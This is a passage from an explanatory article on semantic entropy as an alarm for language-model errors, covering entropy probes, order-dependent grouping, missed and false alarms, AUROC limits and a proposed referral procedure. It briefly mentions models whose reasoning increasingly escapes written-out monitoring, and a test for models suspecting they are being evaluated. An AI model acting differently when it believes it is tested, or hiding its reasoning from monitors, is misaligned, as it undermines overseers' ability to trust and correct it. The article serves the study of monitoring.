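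The work above consists of experiments, proposals and released software, though companies may run such alarms without announcing it. AI companies do run alarms that use a model's internal activity, but to detect misuse. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* (2026) describes systems from Anthropic and Google DeepMind in which a classifier that needs little compute screens for misuse such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, and passes suspicious cases to a language model.

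### Semantic entropy probes

Sampling ten answers to every question is expensive. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, avoid most of the cost by predicting semantic entropy from a model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that represent the text inside the model. A probe takes a weighted sum of these numbers and converts it into a probability that the entropy is high. They train it in four steps:

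1. For each training question, generate one answer without random sampling, and save the hidden state at a chosen token.
2. Sample ten more answers, group them greedily and compute the discrete semantic entropy.
3. Choose the cut between "low" and "high" that keeps the scores on each side as close as possible to their own average.
4. Fit the weights so that the probe predicts the side of the cut on which each question falls.

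The finished probe needs only one answer. It can even use the hidden state at the last token of the question, before the model writes anything, so a system could immediately decline to answer.

The probes predicted high entropy with an AUROC of 0.7 to 0.95, depending on the model and the question set. In one test, Kossen and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B a passage containing the answer to each trivia question. The model's accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, its average entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50, and the probe's predictions fell too, although the probe had not been trained on such passages. The probes were worse than semantic entropy at detecting wrong answers. But for short answers on question sets absent from training, their AUROC was 0.08 to 0.11 higher than that of probes trained directly on correctness.

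The AUROC of 0.7 to 0.95 measures agreement with labels that came from greedy grouping, not whether the grouping was right. If the judge puts answers of different lengths in separate groups, the probe can learn to predict variation in length. Kossen and colleagues used two-way entailment, under which the launch dates always form three groups. But with the relaxed rule and a cut of 0.65, the label for that sample would be "high" in 30% of orders and "low" in the rest. A probe trained on many similar questions would settle near a probability of 0.3 and return it every time, but only because it had averaged over the arbitrary choice of order.

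The cut has a similar problem, because it depends on which other questions are in the training set and not on how much harm a missed error would do. *SEReDeEP* (2025) uses these probes to check systems that answer from retrieved documents, so it depends on the same grouping and the same cut.

### Turning internal activity into text

Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports growing concern at Anthropic that people will catch fewer problems by reading a model's outputs and written reasoning, because more of its thinking happens without being put into words. This makes it more urgent to monitor the model's internal activity directly. One way is to translate that activity into text, which raises the same problem of comparing meanings.

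*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) trains one language model to describe a hidden state in words and another to reconstruct it from the description. The descriptions often contain false details. Claims that recur in the descriptions of several neighboring tokens are more likely to be true, so the researchers give them more weight.

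Counting recurrences requires deciding when two claims are the same. It doesn't require a partition, because each count only involves checking whether other descriptions contain one given claim. But a vague claim can match claims that conflict with each other. "The text mentions a Korean king" would match a description that names Jungjong and another that names Sejong, so it would look better supported than either specific claim. Some of that extra trust is deserved, since a vague claim rules out less and is more likely to be true.

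Their test for whether a model suspects that it is being evaluated avoids the difficulty. A grader compares each description with one fixed idea, that the text is a test, rather than with other descriptions. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grader on 97%. A monitor can work this way if we know in advance what it should detect, but semantic entropy has no fixed idea to compare answers with.

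### Missed alarms

A vague answer can join answers that conflict. In the launch-date sample, the greedy score depends on which answer comes first (0.611 for October, 0.693 for March and 0 for "1998"), so different alarm levels catch the conflict in different shares of random orders:

| Alarm level | First answers that set it off | Share of orders |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | October or March | 80% |
| 0.65 | March only | 30% |
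| 0.7 | none | 0% |

With the level at 0.3, the alarm does not go off for one in five orders, even though eight of the ten answers name a day and the days conflict. Lowering the level further doesn't help, because the score in those orders is 0.

The same thing could happen where mistakes are serious. Farquhar and colleagues mention a model that sometimes correctly gave the target of the drug sotorasib as KRAS G12C and sometimes gave it as KRAS G12D. An answer of just "KRAS" would match both under the relaxed rule. Ambiguous answers can cause the same problem. Artsi and colleagues note that "OD" means "once daily" in Britain and "right eye" in North America, so "apply the drops OD" could match two different instructions.

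Answers that admit ignorance are an extreme case, since ten replies of "unknown" all mean the same thing and so have an entropy of 0. In the biography experiment, Farquhar and colleagues therefore treated uncertainty as maximal when more than half the answers contained words such as "unknown" or "not available". That rule wouldn't catch "1998", which gives the year but not the day.

### False alarms

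Wordy paraphrases can set off an alarm even when the model has no uncertainty about meaning. In the earlier chain of five paraphrases, a cutoff of 0.85 gives an entropy of at least 0.673 whatever order the paraphrases are in, so an alarm set at 0.65 would always sound, even if all five mean the same thing. Different units can also cause a false alarm. An HbA1c (a measure of blood sugar) of 6.5% is the same result as 48 mmol/mol, but a judge that can't convert between the units will count them as different meanings.

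Raising the alarm threshold reduces false alarms from scattered errors. With the earlier judge, which wrongly splits 7.3% of pairs at random, ten answers that all mean the same thing trigger an alarm in 49% of cases at a threshold of 0.3, but in only about 0.6% at 0.65, because an alarm then requires at least three answers that fail to match the first one. However, the higher threshold catches the conflict in the launch dates in only 30% of orders.

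It also doesn't help against systematic errors. A judge that wrongly separates five short answers from five long ones sets off both alarms. NLI judges tend to split answers too much and ordinary encoders tend to merge them too much, so changing the judge can replace false alarms with missed ones.

### Why a good AUROC doesn't settle the matter

An alarm goes off when the score for a single answer passes a fixed threshold. AUROC measures how well the scores rank a whole test set, so a high AUROC doesn't rule out many bad decisions at that threshold.

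Suppose the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, and the AUROC is 0.79, as Farquhar and colleagues reported. A threshold that catches 80% of the wrong answers then also flags 38% of the right ones. If a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, the alarm catches 80 of the 100 errors but also flags about 340 correct answers. An alarm with the same AUROC would be much more useful if half the answers were wrong. Choosing a threshold requires knowing the error rate and how harmful missed errors and false alarms are, which AUROC doesn't take into account.

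AUROC also hides instability in individual cases, as in the earlier example of 100 prompts. The unstable prompts are the ones with vague or partly overlapping answers, so a service that receives many questions about dates could have far more of them than the test set did.

Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) make a related point about calibration in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*. In a calibrated system, answers given with, for example, 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. A system that always reports its overall accuracy as its confidence is perfectly calibrated but can't identify any of its errors. Good calibration on a whole test set also doesn't guarantee good calibration on any particular part of it.

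They then tested scores for consistency. One method, with an AUROC of 0.825, grouped 16 answers by meaning and used a group's share of the answers as the confidence. On a different set of two-step questions, they gave the model the answer to the first step. This makes the task easier, so confidence should not fall, but it fell for 31% of the questions. Matta and colleagues point out that either the model's beliefs are incoherent or its sampled answers don't reflect them. Either way, a score that ranks answers well fails as a probability for one answer.

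### Errors that repeat

The alarm misses some errors no matter how good the grouping is, because a model that always repeats the same mistake has an entropy of 0. In the University of Oxford announcement, Farquhar says that the most dangerous failures happen when a system is confident and systematic.

A semantic entropy probe is meant to predict the same score, so we have no reason to expect it to flag these cases either. Other information inside the model might reveal them. Liang and colleagues give an example in which a small model's sampled answers to a mathematics question agreed on a wrong result while its hidden state lay near a direction associated with uncertainty, but one example doesn't show how often this works. A monitor for high-stakes decisions therefore needs a separate check on the facts, such as a search of reliable documents or a test of the generated program, even when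 the entropy is 0.

### A procedure that allows for borderline cases

A monitor can treat disagreement between reasonable groupings as a result in its own right. The following procedure does this for ten sampled answers:

1. Write down the question that determines which answers count as the same. "On which day did it launch?" is better than "When did it launch?" This costs little when a system does one fixed task, but in open conversation someone has to guess what the user wants.
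2. Judge every pair in both directions and save the results. Greedy grouping can skip the pairs that reveal a conflict. The cost is 90 runs of an NLI judge, compared with as few as 18 for a greedy program.
3. Report the share of intransitive triples, among the triples with at least two matches. Under the relaxed rule, the launch sample has 30 out of 75, or 40%, which is a clear warning that its entropy depends on the grouping.
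4. Regroup the saved results in at least 20 random orders and at several cutoffs. This needs no more runs of the judge. For the launch dates, 20 orders would all miss the score of 0 only about 1% of the time.
5. Sort the pairs into clear matches, clear mismatches and borderline pairs. With an NLI judge, a pair is a clear match if each answer entails the other, and a clear mismatch if the relaxed rule rejects it. Pairs that pass the relaxed rule but fail the strict one are borderline.
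6. Call a grouping admissible if it keeps clear matches together and clear mismatches apart. Sound the alarm if every admissible grouping has an entropy above the level, stay silent if none does, and refer the case to a person if they differ. Also refer it if no grouping is admissible, since the judge's clearest verdicts then contradict each other.

The last step applies the supervaluationist idea that a claim is true if it holds on every admissible way of drawing the boundaries. This step requires only the lowest and highest entropies. Merging only the clear matches gives the highest entropy, because every other admissible grouping merges those groups further, and merging can't raise entropy. Finding the lowest entropy requires a search, which is quick for ten answers. Step 4 can't replace this search, because no order of the launch dates produces three separate groups under the relaxed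 rule.

In the launch sample, October and March are a clear mismatch, and "1998" is borderline with both. Three groupings are admissible, since "1998" can go with October, with March or with neither. The result depends on how much the first step has settled:

| What is settled | Possible entropies | Alarm level 0.3 | Alarm level 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user wants the year | 0 | silent | silent |
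| The user wants the day, and "1998" counts as a separate answer | 1.030 | alarm | alarm |
| The user wants the day, but "1998" could go with either date | 0.611, 0.693 or 1.030 | alarm | refer |
| The user may want the year or the day | 0 to 1.030 | refer | refer |

In the last row, the user is the best person to ask, since they can say in a few words whether the day matters. In the third row, an expert could look up the date or decide how to treat "1998". None of the results depends on which answer the model produced first.

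The main drawback is the work that referrals create. If the monitor refers 5% of 10,000 daily questions and each takes two minutes, someone has to do almost 17 hours of work a day. Treating fewer pairs as borderline reduces the workload but makes the alarm more arbitrary. The procedure also still needs an accurate judge, because a wrong "contradiction" label can keep two paraphrases apart in every admissible grouping and cause a false alarm.

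Researchers have tried several of these steps separately. Bouchard and colleagues shuffled sampled programs, though they always kept the original answer first. Hoche and colleagues varied the cutoff, and Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues compared greedy groups with verdicts on all pairs. The definition of a borderline pair and the rule for choosing between alarm, silence and referral are untested proposals. A fair test would give this procedure and an ordinary alarm the same number of cases for people to review, and count the errors each one lets through.

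### Splitting long texts into claims

The procedure assumes short answers to one question, but a discharge summary or a biography contains many claims. Generating each sentence again doesn't help, because one version may describe a person's family and another their profession. Farquhar and colleagues therefore had a language model split each biography into claims, and compared each claim with three new answers to each of six questions. A claim's score is the average entropy over its six questions.

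This gives each comparison a definite question, as the first step of the procedure requires. It prevents intransitivity between partly overlapping passages, and it identifies the doubtful claim, so a reviewer doesn't have to recheck the whole text. It requires 18 extra answers per claim, or about 130 for a biography of average length in their data, and these answers must then be compared.

Splitting the text into claims was reliable, since Farquhar and colleagues agreed with the list of claims in every case. The main source of errors was the questions, some of which missed the point of the claim. Vague answers also remain a problem, and this was the experiment that used the relaxed rule. A claim that someone was born in France can match both "Paris" and "Lyon", just as it would in a short reply.

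Averaging can also hide a conflict. If all four answers to one question differ and the other five questions have an entropy of 0, the average is 0.23, which is below an alarm level of 0.3. Applying the three-way rule to each question and reporting the worst result would avoid this, but badly written questions would cause more alarms.

Some errors don't belong to any single claim. A model may repeat both "born in 1985" and "graduated from university in 1990" when it answers again, although they can hardly both be true of one person. Omissions are even harder to detect, because a missing fact gives the monitor no claim to check. Artsi and colleagues describe a study of emergency visits in which 47% of GPT-4's summaries left out clinically relevant information.
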